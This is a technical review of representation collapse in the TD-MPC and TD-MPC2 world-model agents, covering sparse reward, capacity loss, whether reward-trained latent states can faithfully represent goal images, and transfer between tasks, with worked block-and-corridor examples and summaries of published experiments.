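In Han and colleagues' experiments on real robots, the comparison agent RLPD trained its encoder only on value prediction. It never succeeded at block pushing, even with a fixed, detailed reward and twice the usual number of episodes. However, RLPD had no latent dynamics or planner, and it learned a simulated version of the task from state vectors, so slow learning from images is at least as plausible an explanation as collapse.

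Stop-gradients and reward and value prediction probably protect against collapse in different ways. A stop-gradient removes a force that shrinks the latent states, but it doesn't distinguish useful features from useless ones. It matters most early in training, when value estimates are poor and the agent may have seen few informative rewards. Reward and value prediction penalise a constant encoder regardless of how training produced it, and they favour features that matter for the task. They can also reverse collapse, as they did in DonutWorld after a few thousand updates.

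The claim that reward and value prediction prevent collapse in TD-MPC2 remains an inference. It rests mainly on the fact that a constant encoder can't minimise those losses, but training doesn't always find the minimum. None of these experiments ran the test the claim needs, which would involve training the agent once with reward and value gradients blocked from the encoder and once with the stop-gradient removed, while measuring the spread and rank of the latent states as well as the returns.

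## What happens when reward is sparse

Reward and value prediction can make an encoder keep states apart only if some rewards in the agent's data differ. With sparse reward, almost all of them are zero, so these losses penalise a collapsed encoder very little, and before the first reward they don't penalise it at all. TD-MPC2 fails on many sparse-reward tasks, but we can't tell from most experiments whether its encoder lost information or the agent never found the reward.

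### Before the first reward

Suppose the robot arm has moved at random for an hour without pushing the block onto the marked spot. Every reward in the replay buffer is 0, so all observations appear bisimilar in the data. A constant encoder then has zero loss on all three terms. Its consistency loss is zero as usual, the reward head correctly predicts 0, and the value head also predicts 0 because its target is 0 + γ × 0. TD-MPC2's heads can also fit these zeros by putting all their probability on zero.

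TD-MPC's encoder gets no gradient from the reward and value losses while every reward is 0. Hansen and colleagues initialise the last layer of the reward and value heads to zero to reduce early bias, so both heads predict exactly 0 from the first update, which is correct until a nonzero reward appears. Until then, only the consistency loss trains the encoder, and the slowly updated target encoder is the only defence against collapse.

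Some other agents train their encoders to make latent distances match a bisimulation metric, and for them the lack of reward is more dangerous. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, use an earlier result by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, which says that under a fixed policy no two states can be further apart than

c_R / (1 − c_T) × (largest difference in expected reward)

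where c_R and c_T are the weights the metric gives to differences in reward and in next states. If all rewards are zero, so is every distance, and training pulls all latent states to one point. TD-MPC's losses allow that outcome but don't require it.

Liang and colleagues replace the recorded rewards in the metric with random samples from a learned reward predictor, whose variance can't fall below a set minimum. Two samples almost always differ, so the distances stay positive. If the predictor gives two states the same mean and standard deviation σ, the expected absolute difference between their samples is 2σ/√π, whichever states they are. The noise means that latent states don't all have to coincide, but it doesn't indicate which ones should be far apart. The agent did well on robot-arm and maze tasks, but it also used the metric to reward exploration, so its scores don't isolate the metric's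 effect on the encoder.

Results from *LeWorldModel* without its regularizer give an idea of how badly a model can do with no reward signal and no other protection against collapse. The regularizer is an extra loss that keeps the latent states spread out. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) compared models with and without it. Removing it cut the prediction error by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, but success rates on four tasks fell from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18% and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes. A collapsed model still succeeded in almost half its attempts at one task, so a moderate success rate doesn't prove that an encoder has avoided collapse.

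### What a rare reward costs a constant encoder

Once the block has reached the spot a few times, a constant encoder makes errors. Suppose the reward is 1 on a fraction p of transitions and 0 on the rest, and the action doesn't help to predict which. The best constant prediction is p, and its mean squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With cross-entropy, the best the reward head can do is give probability p to a reward of 1. If the two rewards fall in different bins, the extra loss is

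−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Share of transitions with reward | Squared-error cost | Cross-entropy cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |

Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.01 cuts the squared-error loss by a factor of 25 and the cross-entropy loss by a factor of 12. TD-MPC2's cross-entropy loss therefore shrinks somewhat less than TD-MPC's squared-error loss, but it still becomes very small.

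Collapse raises the reward loss but lowers the consistency loss. At p = 0.01, perfect reward prediction lowers TD-MPC2's total loss by 0.1 × 0.056 = 0.0056. The consistency loss has a weight of 20, so, ignoring value prediction, an encoder that separates the rewarded states beats a constant one only if the average squared error between its predicted and encoded latent states is below 0.00028. It can achieve this by placing the two groups of states very close together and relying on a steep reward head, but then the latent states differ only slightly between the groups. For TD-MPC, the corresponding threshold is about 0.0025.

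Rare rewards also reach the encoder irregularly. A batch of 256 three-step segments contains 768 transitions, so if one transition in 10,000 has a reward, most batches contain none. TD-MPC partly compensates by oversampling segments with large value errors, which often include the rare rewards, whereas TD-MPC2 samples uniformly.

### Why value prediction can't start from nothing

Values vary more than sparse rewards do. For example, an agent might move through a corridor of 100 positions, one position per step, and receive a reward of 1 for stepping out of the last position and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.99, the last position has a value of 1, the one before it 0.99, and the first about 0.37. If the data cover all positions equally, the values have a variance of about 0.033, compared with 0.0099 for the rewards. In a corridor of 1,000 positions, the variances are 0.040 and 0.0010,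 a 40-fold difference. Value prediction therefore seems to be the better safeguard, especially when reward is very sparse.

The loss weights partly offset this. TD-MPC weights value errors a fifth as heavily as reward errors, so in the shorter corridor, collapse raises the total loss less through value errors than through reward errors.

A more serious problem is that these are the correct values, which the agent has yet to learn. If the encoder is constant, the value head gives the same estimate v everywhere, including beyond the end of the corridor. The value target is then

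r + γv

and it differs between positions only because r does. Its variance is 0.0099, exactly that of the reward, so the value head gives the encoder no information that the reward head doesn't already provide. The estimate settles at v = 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which means that the model rates the first position as highly as the last.

The encoder learns to separate the positions gradually. Once the reward has made it separate the last position from the others, the value head can give that position its own value. The position before it then gets a different target from the rest, which favours separating that one too, and so on back along the corridor. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar spread in a 10 × 10 grid with one rewarded cell. After 10 iterations, a signal computed from learned values was strong only near the goal, and by iteration 100 it covered the whole grid.

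An untrained encoder's random weights usually map different positions to different latent states, so values can start to spread as soon as a reward arrives. But the encoder may lose those differences if training runs for a long time before the first reward.

### The loop between encoder and exploration

A poor encoder makes reward harder to find, and without reward the encoder gets no task signal to improve it. Li and colleagues explain that when all predicted rewards and values are zero, every candidate plan has the same score. TD-MPC's planner then keeps 64 arbitrary candidates and weights them equally. The average of 64 independent random actions varies only an eighth as much as a single one, so each round of planning moves the search only slightly and in no particular direction.

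The arm still moves because the planner adds randomness to its actions, and it occasionally bumps into the block. But it's unlikely to keep pushing in the same direction long enough to move the block to the spot. The replay buffer fills with more zero rewards, and training continues as before.

Even a perfect encoder may not help when reward is sparse. If the reward lies beyond the planning horizon and the value head hasn't yet learned to predict it, the correct reward prediction for every candidate action sequence is zero, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. A robot that wanders aimlessly is therefore only weak evidence of collapse.

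Rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states can break the loop. Random network distillation does this by training one network to copy the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The agent earns a bonus in states where the copy is still poor, which count as new. If both networks take the latent state as input, though, this method also depends on the encoder. If the encoder maps every observation to the same latent state, there is only one output to copy, and the bonus disappears everywhere once the network has learned it.

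### Capacity loss

The best direct evidence that sparse reward can damage a network's representation comes from agents without a world model. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn Atari games by predicting value. They ran thousands of game frames through each network, took the outputs of its last hidden layer (the features) and counted the singular values above a small threshold. This count, called the feature rank, falls if the features span fewer directions or all shrink toward zero.

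Lyle and colleagues compared Pong, where points come often, with Montezuma's Revenge, where they are very rare. Feature rank declined consistently only in sparse-reward games. The decline was steepest in QR-DQN, an agent that makes many value predictions from the same features. When another agent also had to predict randomly generated rewards, it had a higher feature rank on Montezuma's Revenge and scored better.

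A simplified model explains why the features might disappear. Suppose a very large number of linear heads, with fixed random weights, all predict value from the same feature vector φ(s). If the reward is always zero, the target for each head is γ times its own prediction for the next state. The features stop changing only when

φ(s) = γE[φ(s′)]

for every state s. The longest feature vector can then be no longer than γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, its length must be zero.

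TD-MPC doesn't start out with this problem because its value heads initially output zero rather than random values, so they don't change the encoder until a reward arrives. In TD-MPC2, SimNorm also prevents the latent state from shrinking to zero. Both agents have a consistency loss, which the Atari agents lacked. Lyle and colleagues didn't measure damage from sparse reward in TD-MPC2, but their results make it plausible.

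They also describe a subtler kind of damage, which they call capacity loss, where a network that has trained on a series of targets can become slower to learn new ones. To test for it, they saved Atari agents at different points in training and trained each saved network to match the outputs of a random one. In most games, networks from later in training did this slightly worse. In a separate test on images of handwritten digits, small networks got worse over 30 successive tasks, while sufficiently large ones got better. For an agent with sparse reward, capacity loss could mean that the network is slow to learn from the first reward when it arrives.

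Lyle and colleagues observed that a collapse in feature rank delayed learning in one run on a version of Pong with fewer rewards. The agent made progress only after the rank had recovered. Across the harder Atari games, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half as much as an average human player, but a high rank didn't guarantee a good score.

One remedy, InFeR, adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to stay close to scaled-up versions of their initial values. It doesn't use reward or change the agent's exploration rule. A simple agent that explores by sometimes acting at random had scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge throughout training. With InFeR, it eventually overtook Rainbow, a more sophisticated agent with a better exploration method. Attaching the features of a random network didn't produce a similar gain, so the benefit seems to come from how InFeR changes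 the training of the whole network.

This is good evidence that poor exploration wasn't the only obstacle. It doesn't separate the two causes completely, because an agent with better features also chooses different actions and so collects different data.

### Failures of TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

TD-MPC can learn some sparse-reward tasks. Six of the 15 DMControl tasks in Hansen and colleagues' main comparison have sparse rewards, and TD-MPC matched or beat the other agents on most of the 15. They single out Finger Turn Hard as an exception, where TD-MPC needed more data than SAC, an agent without a world model, and they attribute this to exploration.

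Li and colleagues ran harder tests in which agents had to learn 20 simulated manipulation tasks from images. TD-MPC2 failed on all of them when the only reward was 1 for completing the task. The demonstrations for the other methods came from TD-MPC2 agents trained with detailed rewards and exact state information, so the algorithm could evidently handle such tasks under easier conditions. Because both the rewards and the observations differed, we can't attribute the failure to sparse reward alone.

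Li and colleagues argue that flat reward predictions deprive the encoder of a training signal. As evidence, they plot predicted rewards across many states, and TD-MPC2's are almost flat. But the plot leaves out successful states and shows only those where the true reward is zero, so accurate predictions would also be flat. The plot confirms that the planner has nothing to follow, but it doesn't show whether the latent states are distinct.

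Their method, SLOPE, trains the reward head on a denser signal:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) is the agent's own estimate of the best value available from s. In the corridor, with exact values, each step forward would earn exactly 0. A step back from a position worth γᵏ would earn −(1 − γ²)γᵏ, which is about −0.012 at a distance of 50 steps. The reward head therefore has something to predict at every position. If the encoder is constant, however, Φ is constant too, and the extra terms just subtract the same amount from every reward. SLOPE can amplify a distinction but can't create the first one.

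SLOPE also makes value estimates slightly optimistic by penalising underestimates a little more than overestimates. In tests without demonstrations, it learned tasks on which TD-MPC2's returns stayed near zero. The denser signal both helps the planner and trains the encoder, so this result fits either explanation of TD-MPC2's failure.

A version for DreamerV3, which trains its encoder partly by reconstruction, is more informative. Li and colleagues did not change the world model's training and used the denser signal only to learn values and behaviour. Performance on two sparse-reward tasks still improved substantially. Sparse reward can evidently limit an agent's performance even when a decoder protects the encoder from collapse.

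Bonuses for novelty gave mixed results. Li and colleagues added three kinds to an agent that had demonstrations. Random network distillation, which used latent states as input, helped a lot on a pick-and-place task, so the encoder had probably not collapsed completely. On a task that required inserting a peg precisely into a hole, all three bonuses made the agent worse, while SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues think the bonuses drew the robot toward unfamiliar movements and away from the few that work.

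There is still little evidence on how other decoder-free designs perform when reward is sparse. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) found that a version of Dreamer without a decoder could match the original on the survival game Crafter if it also learned to predict latent states. The paper leaves complex environments with sparse reward to future work.

### What demonstrations fix

Demonstrations show the agent where the reward is, and they can also train the encoder directly. Hansen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *MODEM*, built an agent, MoDem, that adds them to TD-MPC in three phases:

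- The encoder and policy learn to predict the demonstrated actions, which is known as behaviour cloning.
- The resulting policy, with some added noise, collects the first data for the world model.
- TD-MPC training continues, with demonstrations making up much more of each batch than of the data as a whole.

The last step directly increases the loss that a collapsed representation incurs. If 2% of demonstrated transitions have a reward and demonstrations fill half of each batch, at least 1% of the sampled transitions have a reward, even if the robot never succeeds by itself.

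Hansen and colleagues tested MoDem on 18 sparse-reward tasks, with five demonstrations and 100,000 steps of practice for each. It solved all 15 robot-arm tasks and averaged 53% success on the three simulated-hand tasks. None of the other methods achieved anything notable on the hand tasks. One of these was TD-MPC with the same demonstrations simply added to its replay buffer, where new data soon outnumbered them. Its failure shows that a few rewarded transitions in the buffer are not enough.

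MoDem still learned the hand tasks from a single demonstration, which Hansen and colleagues take as a sign that exploration is the main obstacle. Another of their experiments supports this: with a pretrained image encoder whose weights were frozen, so that it couldn't collapse during training, MoDem learned more slowly than with an encoder trained from scratch. Any trainable layers above the frozen encoder could still have lost information, but losing the image features clearly wasn't MoDem's main problem.

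Behaviour cloning may nevertheless have protected MoDem's encoder, since having to predict demonstrated actions can keep an encoder from merging different states. If the demonstrator pushes left in one state and right in another, an encoder that merges the two can't predict both actions. *JEPA Policy* (2026) measured this effect in a robot agent that learns only from demonstrations, by predicting actions and future latent states. Removing the action loss reduced the encoder's effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions its outputs use, from 181 to 24 out of 384.

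## Whether a reward-trained latent can represent a goal state

Reward training guarantees that an encoder can represent a goal only if the training reward already separates that goal from every other outcome. For any other goal, the latent state may keep the necessary information, but the losses don't require it. Experiments show that trained encoders often keep more information than the losses require, but keeping the information isn't enough for a planner that relies on latent distance.

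### When a latent goal is faithful

Let G be the set of states that count as success. If a block has to reach a certain spot and the lighting doesn't matter, G contains that arrangement under every kind of lighting. A latent goal is faithful to G only if no state outside G has the same latent state as one inside it:

if s is in G and h(s) = h(s′), then s′ is in G

If the encoder maps a goal state and a non-goal state to the same latent, no threshold on latent distance can separate them.

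When the reward and consistency losses are both zero, the encoder separates any two states that are not bisimilar, meaning that some sequence of actions would earn them different rewards. This guarantees a faithful goal only when every bisimulation class lies entirely inside G or entirely outside it. States inside G then never share a latent state with states outside it. If a class contains states both inside and outside G, an encoder with one latent state per class merges them and still achieves zero loss. Predicting optimal values doesn't help, because bisimilar states have the same optimal values.

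The classes depend on the training reward, which may be unrelated to the new goal. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) recommends that a latent state for control preserve the distinctions that affect optimal value, and cites MuZero as proof that an agent can succeed while discarding other detail. That is good advice for an agent with one fixed task, but a later goal picture may show the detail that was discarded.

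### Two blocks on a line

Suppose a red block and a blue block each occupy one of four cells in a row. Each action moves one block one cell to the left or right, and a move past either end does nothing. The blocks can share a cell, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 states. The reward is 1 when the red block is in cell 4 and 0 otherwise.

Blue never affects the reward, but red's position does, because the reward is one move away when red is in cell 3, two when it is in cell 2 and three when it is in cell 1. The encoder therefore has to separate only four classes, one for each position of red, and can merge the four states within each class.

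Now suppose the agent is given a goal picture with red in cell 2 and blue in cell 3. If the encoder keeps only the four classes, four states match this picture, one for each position of blue, and three of them are wrong. An agent that starts with red in cell 2 and blue in cell 1 is already at latent distance zero, so it counts as successful before it moves, even though blue is two cells away from where it should be.

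This encoder cannot faithfully represent any single arrangement of the two blocks as a goal, because it gives each arrangement the same latent state as three others. It can faithfully represent the goal "red in cell 2, blue anywhere", even though the agent never earned a reward for having red in cell 2. A reward-trained latent state can represent many goals that were never rewarded, as long as they concern features that affect reward.

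### Blocks that obstruct each other

Suppose instead that the blocks can't share a cell, and a move into an occupied cell does nothing. This leaves 12 states. The blocks can never change order, so the outcome depends on which block is on the right.

If red is on the right, blue's position matters. One test is to try moving red left, then right, from cell 3. If blue is in cell 2, the first move fails and the second takes red to cell 4, which earns a reward. If blue is in cell 1, red moves to cell 2 and back to cell 3 and earns nothing. Similar tests distinguish all six states in which red is on the right, so each of these states is now a faithful goal.

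If blue is to the right of red, red can never reach cell 4. All six of these states earn 0 forever, so they form a single class. The goal of red in cell 2 and blue in cell 3 is in this class, so it matches five wrong states. In four of the five, even red is in the wrong cell. The earlier starting state, with blue in cell 1, no longer matches the goal, but the agent can't reach the goal from there either.

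| | Blocks pass through each other | Blocks obstruct each other |
|---|---|---|
| States | 16 | 12 |
| Classes the encoder must separate | 4 | 7 |
| Single arrangements that are faithful goals | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong states that match "red 2, blue 3" | 3 | 5 |

Physical contact can force an encoder to record an object that is not part of the reward function. But contact can also make reward unreachable, in which case the encoder may merge all the remaining states. For example, if a robot is rewarded only for placing one block and that block falls irretrievably off the table, all arrangements of the other objects become bisimilar.

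### Why the planner finds the cheapest match

When several states match a latent goal, a planner tends to reach the one that takes the fewest moves. Suppose the blocks can pass through each other, both start in cell 1, and the goal is again red in cell 2 and blue in cell 3. This takes one move for red and two for blue. But the latent distance drops to zero after red's move alone, so an agent that stops at zero distance leaves blue in cell 1.

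Planning exactly three moves ahead doesn't solve the problem. There are 4³ = 64 possible plans, and 21 of them end with red in cell 2. All 21 have a latent distance of zero, but only three also put blue in cell 3. The planner therefore ranks those three no higher than the other 18, and adding a penalty for block movement would favour plans that leave blue where it is.

If the encoder doesn't record part of the task, the planner can skip that part without worsening its predicted score. Sampling more plans or improving the latent dynamics doesn't help, because the correct plans still wouldn't score any better.

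### Permitted losses and actual losses

The encoder in these examples discards everything the losses allow it to discard, but real encoders may keep much more. For instance, if the blocks can pass through each other, blue's moves are perfectly predictable, so an encoder can record blue's position without increasing the loss.

The object-counting experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that an encoder can lose such information in practice. Their reward-trained latent states kept little besides the count, even though shape and colour stayed the same throughout an episode and the encoder could have recorded them without penalty. A picture of four red squares would probably have been a poor latent goal for that model, since four blue circles would have produced nearly the same latent state. However, the model had no stop-gradient, so TD-MPC2, which has one, might have kept more.

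*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined MuZero's latent states on simple tasks, including Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The latent states largely recovered the true state space, though some parts were compressed or stretched. In Mountain Car, though, position and velocity both determine how soon the car reaches the top, so reward training had to preserve them. The result doesn't show whether reward training also preserves features that never affect reward.

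*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reconstructed observations from MuZero's latent states in two board games and three Atari games. It trained the decoder together with the agent and increased the weight of the decoder's loss for the Atari games. The reconstructions therefore can't show what information the latent states would have kept with reward-based training alone.

### Probes of TD-MPC and TD-MPC2

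A linear probe is a simple model trained to read a known feature, such as an object's position, from the latent state. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) used such probes on TD-MPC in a grid of rooms, where the agent could turn or move forward. They trained TD-MPC in one room with a reward that increased as the agent got closer to a target, then froze the model and tested it in other rooms.

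Probes for the agent's direction and position within the room didn't always work in the new rooms. They failed most when the agent observed its absolute coordinates and the researchers shifted the room without changing its layout. They worked better when the agent observed its distances to nearby walls. This matters for latent goals because the encoder may represent a familiar arrangement differently when it appears in a picture from a new setting. However, the experiment didn't test features irrelevant to reward, since the reward depended on position and direction affected where the agent could go next.

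In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested TD-MPC2 in more detail. They trained 35 agents to swing up a pendulum, with five random seeds for each of seven settings. The agents received 32 numbers that a fixed random network computed from the pendulum's three observed quantities. The researchers then fitted a linear map from latent states back to those 32 numbers and compared predicted trajectories with a simulator.

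A score of 1 means a perfect trajectory, and 0 means an error as large as predicting no movement at all. For comparison, a "memorizer" made predictions by looking up the most similar recorded observation. In a second test, Francisco and colleagues altered the latent state and compared the model's response with the simulator's. Here lower numbers are better, and a model that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1. With the standard settings, the averages were:

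| Steps ahead | TD-MPC2 score | Memorizer score | Error after altering the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.01 | below 0 | 2.09 |

At ten steps, TD-MPC2 beat the memorizer by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven settings. Its latent states evidently contained information about the pendulum's motion that a linear map could recover. But the score allows for differences in timing, so it doesn't show that the model predicted when the pendulum would reach each point. A simulator with substantially wrong values for gravity, damping and motor strength scored about the same.

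The second test gave less favourable results. At 10 and 25 steps, the average error was above 1 in every setting, so ignoring the change would have been more accurate than the model's response. These tests used states outside the training data, and the linear map may have missed information that the model stored in another form, so the results may understate how well TD-MPC2 represents ordinary pendulum states.

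Neither result shows whether TD-MPC2 can represent an arbitrary goal. The agents learned from the swing-up task's reward, and Francisco and colleagues didn't give them a latent goal to reach. The pendulum's angle and velocity both affect future reward, so the task has no equivalent of the blue block. A better test would add a movable object unrelated to the reward.

### Useful distances between latent states

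A latent representation that separates goal states from other states makes it possible to recognise the goal. A planner that minimises latent distance also needs nearby latent states to represent nearby situations, or it may rank a worse plan above a better one.

Suppose an encoder records both blocks but gives blue little weight:

z = (red's cell, 0.1 × blue's cell)

When the goal is red in cell 2 and blue in cell 3, placing red correctly but leaving blue in cell 1 gives a latent distance of 0.2. Placing blue correctly but putting red in cell 3 gives a distance of 1. The planner ranks the first outcome higher, although it is two moves from the goal and the second is one. A linear probe wouldn't reveal the problem because it could read both positions perfectly. The goal has a distance of zero, but a prediction error of 0.2 could make leaving blue in cell 1 indistinguishable from reaching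 the goal.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, give a condition under which latent distance ranks plans correctly. They assume that the encoder never changes distances by too much:

μ‖s − s′‖ ≤ ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Let cᵢ and cⱼ be the true distances from the goal after plans i and j, and suppose each predicted final latent state is within e of the correct one. The planner then ranks plan i ahead of plan j whenever

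μcⱼ > Lcᵢ + 2e

With L = 1, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.1, a plan that ends one unit from the goal is guaranteed to rank above only those plans that end more than 2.4 units from it. If the encoder maps the goal and a different state that some plan reaches to the same latent, μ must be zero and the condition cannot hold.

Wang and colleagues also showed that linear probes are a poor test of how well latent distances match real ones. They compared four versions of LeWorldModel, none of which had collapsed, on pushing a T-shaped block. Probes for the state and actions performed almost equally well on all four, with differences of at most 0.03 in R², the share of variation that a probe explains. Yet success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The more successful versions also learned to predict actions, which raised the average rank correlation between latent and real distances over random plans from 0.28 to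 about 0.41.

That correlation doesn't fully explain the success rates, because two versions with nearly the same correlation succeeded 64% and 93% of the time. Each version was also trained only once. As the planner narrowed its search to the best candidates, the correlation fell to around zero for every version, so latent distance no longer separated good plans from slightly worse ones.

One of the four versions also had reward and value heads, which might have shown how these affect latent distance. But Wang and colleagues found that its reward used the wrong coordinates, so it didn't measure the block's position as intended. They rightly treat that version as exploratory.

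Latent distance can also be a poor guide to true distance when the goal is far away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared the two for 7,140 pairs of positions in an arena. The correlation was 0.67 for positions less than 20 units apart but below 0.13 for those more than 40 units apart. Beyond about 120 units the correlation was slightly negative, so a planner could move away from the goal while its score improved.

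Better latent dynamics may not fix this. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that planners failed to reach distant goals even with exact dynamics. In another test, even when distance to the goal fell steadily along an expert's demonstration, ranking actions by that distance could fail to place the expert's next actions above random ones. Changing how the planner measures distance may be more useful. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) improved planning by measuring distance only along selected directions, without changing the latent states. This can remove irrelevant differences without restoring information the encoder has lost.

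Distances between TD-MPC2's latent states can be misleading for two further reasons. Its reward and value heads can respond strongly to a small change in the latent state, so two states with an important difference may be close together. SimNorm also limits how far apart latent states can be. If each of its 64 groups puts nearly all its weight on one coordinate, the squared distance between two latent states is about twice the number of groups in which they differ. A group that used a separate coordinate for each of the four cells would place cell 1 as far from cell 2 as from cell 4.

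### Comparisons on reaching goals

Two papers compare TD-MPC2 with other methods on goal-reaching tasks, but their results depend on what rewards it received and how it was given the goal. Its reward and value heads take a latent state and an action as input, but no goal. If the planner uses only those heads, changing the goal image doesn't change the actions it selects unless the image is part of the observation. If the planner instead minimises distance to the goal in latent space, the test measures how well the latent state represents goals.

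In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues trained every model on the same fixed dataset of expert block pushing. Each test took a start image from a recorded trajectory and a goal image from 25 steps later, and gave the agent 50 steps to reach the goal. They also reported results for Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube.

| Method | Pushing a T-shaped block | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |
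| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| PLDM, a world model trained without reward | 78% | 62% |
| DINO-WM, which uses a frozen, pretrained image encoder | 92% | 86% |
| Behaviour cloning with a goal image | 75% | 84% |

Maes and colleagues don't specify where TD-MPC2's rewards came from or how it received the goal. They describe planning in general as using a cost for reaching the goal, but say TD-MPC2 plans with its learned terminal value. Its low scores could therefore come from poor latent distances or from planning that didn't target the pictured goal.

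TD-MPC2's 4% success rate on Cube suggests that its problem wasn't simply an inability to recognise the goal. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports that 183 of 250 test episodes on Cube started with the cube already in the goal region, so an agent can score well by leaving the cube alone. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, random actions succeeded in 48% of episodes, and a collapsed version of LeWorldModel succeeded in 53%. If Maes and colleagues used similar starting positions, we would expect an agent that simply couldn't recognise the goal to score much higher than 4%. LeWorldModel scored 72% in one comparison and 74% in the other, which suggests that the conditions were similar.

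TD-MPC2 may instead have moved the cube out of place. This would fit Maes and colleagues' suspicion that its planner chose actions unlike those in the training data. In their plots of the block-pushing task, the latent states that TD-MPC2 visited under its policy network also quickly drifted away from the training data. The scores are therefore better evidence that TD-MPC2 learns poorly from fixed data than that its encoder discards goals.

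In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2 with their own world model, TC-WM. TC-WM compresses the output of a frozen, pretrained image encoder into a small latent state. It trains this state to reconstruct that output and to match measurements of the robot's body, such as joint positions. For navigation and block pushing, TC-WM's planner minimises the latent distance to a goal image. For three robot-arm tasks, a separate network generates a path of future latent states, and another computes the actions.

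TC-WM was the only method to beat DINO-WM on all three robot-arm tasks, and it matched the best competitors on the easier tasks. But Fu and colleagues modified TD-MPC2 by training it on fixed data and adding a decoder whose reconstruction loss also updated the latent state. Their version therefore wasn't decoder-free, and its latent state could contain information that reward and value prediction would not have preserved.

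It is also unclear what rewards TD-MPC2 was trained on. The robot-arm recordings included rewards, but Fu and colleagues describe the overall setting as reward-free and say their datasets had no dense reward. They don't specify what reward TD-MPC2 used in the other tasks or whether its planner used latent distance, so we can't tell from its results how well an ordinary TD-MPC2 encoder represents goals.

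The MuZero comparison has a similar problem. Fu and colleagues gave MuZero the same frozen image encoder as TC-WM and switched off its reward and value heads because the data had no suitable rewards. They trained it to predict latent states and copy recorded actions, so its performance is not evidence about a latent state trained on reward.

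## What happens when the task changes after training

A reward-trained encoder can serve a new task if it still separates the states that need to be told apart in that task. If it has merged them, new reward and value heads can't recover the distinction, and the encoder needs more training. In most published tests, pretrained agents learn new tasks faster than agents that start from scratch. But these tests usually involve closely related tasks or retrain the whole network, so they show little about what the encoder had discarded.

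### Three ways a task can change

In the example of two blocks that can pass through each other, an encoder learned from a reward for the red block being in cell 4 and kept only that block's position. What the agent needs next depends on how the task changes.

| Change | Example | Networks to retrain | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward, based on distinctions the encoder kept | red in cell 2 | reward and value heads | none expected |
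| New reward, based on distinctions it dropped | blue in cell 4 | encoder, dynamics and heads | reward error stays high |
| New goal picture, no further training | red in cell 2, blue in cell 3 | none | none, even when the agent fails |

If the latent dynamics are exact, checking immediate rewards is enough to tell whether the old latent states work for a new reward. States that share a latent state will still share one after the same action. So if the new reward never differs between such states, later rewards can't differ either, and the states are bisimilar under the new task too. With red in cell 2, the new reward head only has to output 1 for one of the four latent states and 0 for the others. The old dynamics still work, and a new value head can learn from them.

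The heads can't accurately predict a reward for blue in cell 4, however, because each latent state covers all four positions of blue. If these positions are equally common, the best prediction is always 0.25, with a mean squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. More training of the heads can't reduce this error. But the error shows up in the reward loss, and once the encoder can change, reducing it trains the encoder to separate blue's positions.

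A practical test is to freeze the encoder, train a new reward head, and compare its error on fresh data with that of the best constant prediction. The comparison matters most when the new reward is sparse, because then even a constant prediction has a small error.

When the goal is given as a picture, there are no recorded rewards to expose the agent's error. The latent distance falls to zero as soon as red is in the right cell, wherever blue is. In their TD-MPC2 paper, Hansen and colleagues suggest that the distance to a goal in an existing learned representation could serve as a reward. If that representation were the agent's own encoder, further training wouldn't help, because the reward wouldn't depend on blue's position and so wouldn't train the encoder to represent it. A separate representation that records blue's position would avoid this problem.

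### From walking to running

Hansen and colleagues tested how well TD-MPC transfers between tasks on two simulated bodies, one with two legs and one with four. They trained agents to walk and then continued training them to run, training each version five times. They used the same hyperparameters as for agents that learned to run from scratch.

| Starting point for the running task | Speed of learning |
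|---|---|
| Walking agent, all networks trainable | considerably faster than from scratch |
| Walking agent, encoder frozen | nearly as fast as with all networks trainable |
| Walking agent, encoder and dynamics frozen | much slower than with only the encoder frozen |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the encoder transfers well, while the latent dynamics are more task-specific. This is surprising at first, because the body obeys the same physics whether it walks or runs, so a perfect dynamics model for walking would also work for running.

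This is most likely because the walking data contain few fast movements. The dynamics network has to predict how the body responds to speeds and actions that are rare in its training data, whereas the encoder only has to give the new observations distinct latent states. Training on reward and value errors over several steps may also make the dynamics network accurate mainly for features that matter to walking.

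The relative sizes of the networks may also explain the result. For the two-legged body with state vectors as input, the listed layer sizes give the encoder about 19,000 of the agent's 1.5 million parameters and the dynamics network about 317,000. Freezing the encoder therefore fixes only about 1% of the agent's parameters, and the dynamics network can still adapt to it. Hansen and colleagues didn't test frozen dynamics with a trainable encoder, so it may have been enough for either network to change.

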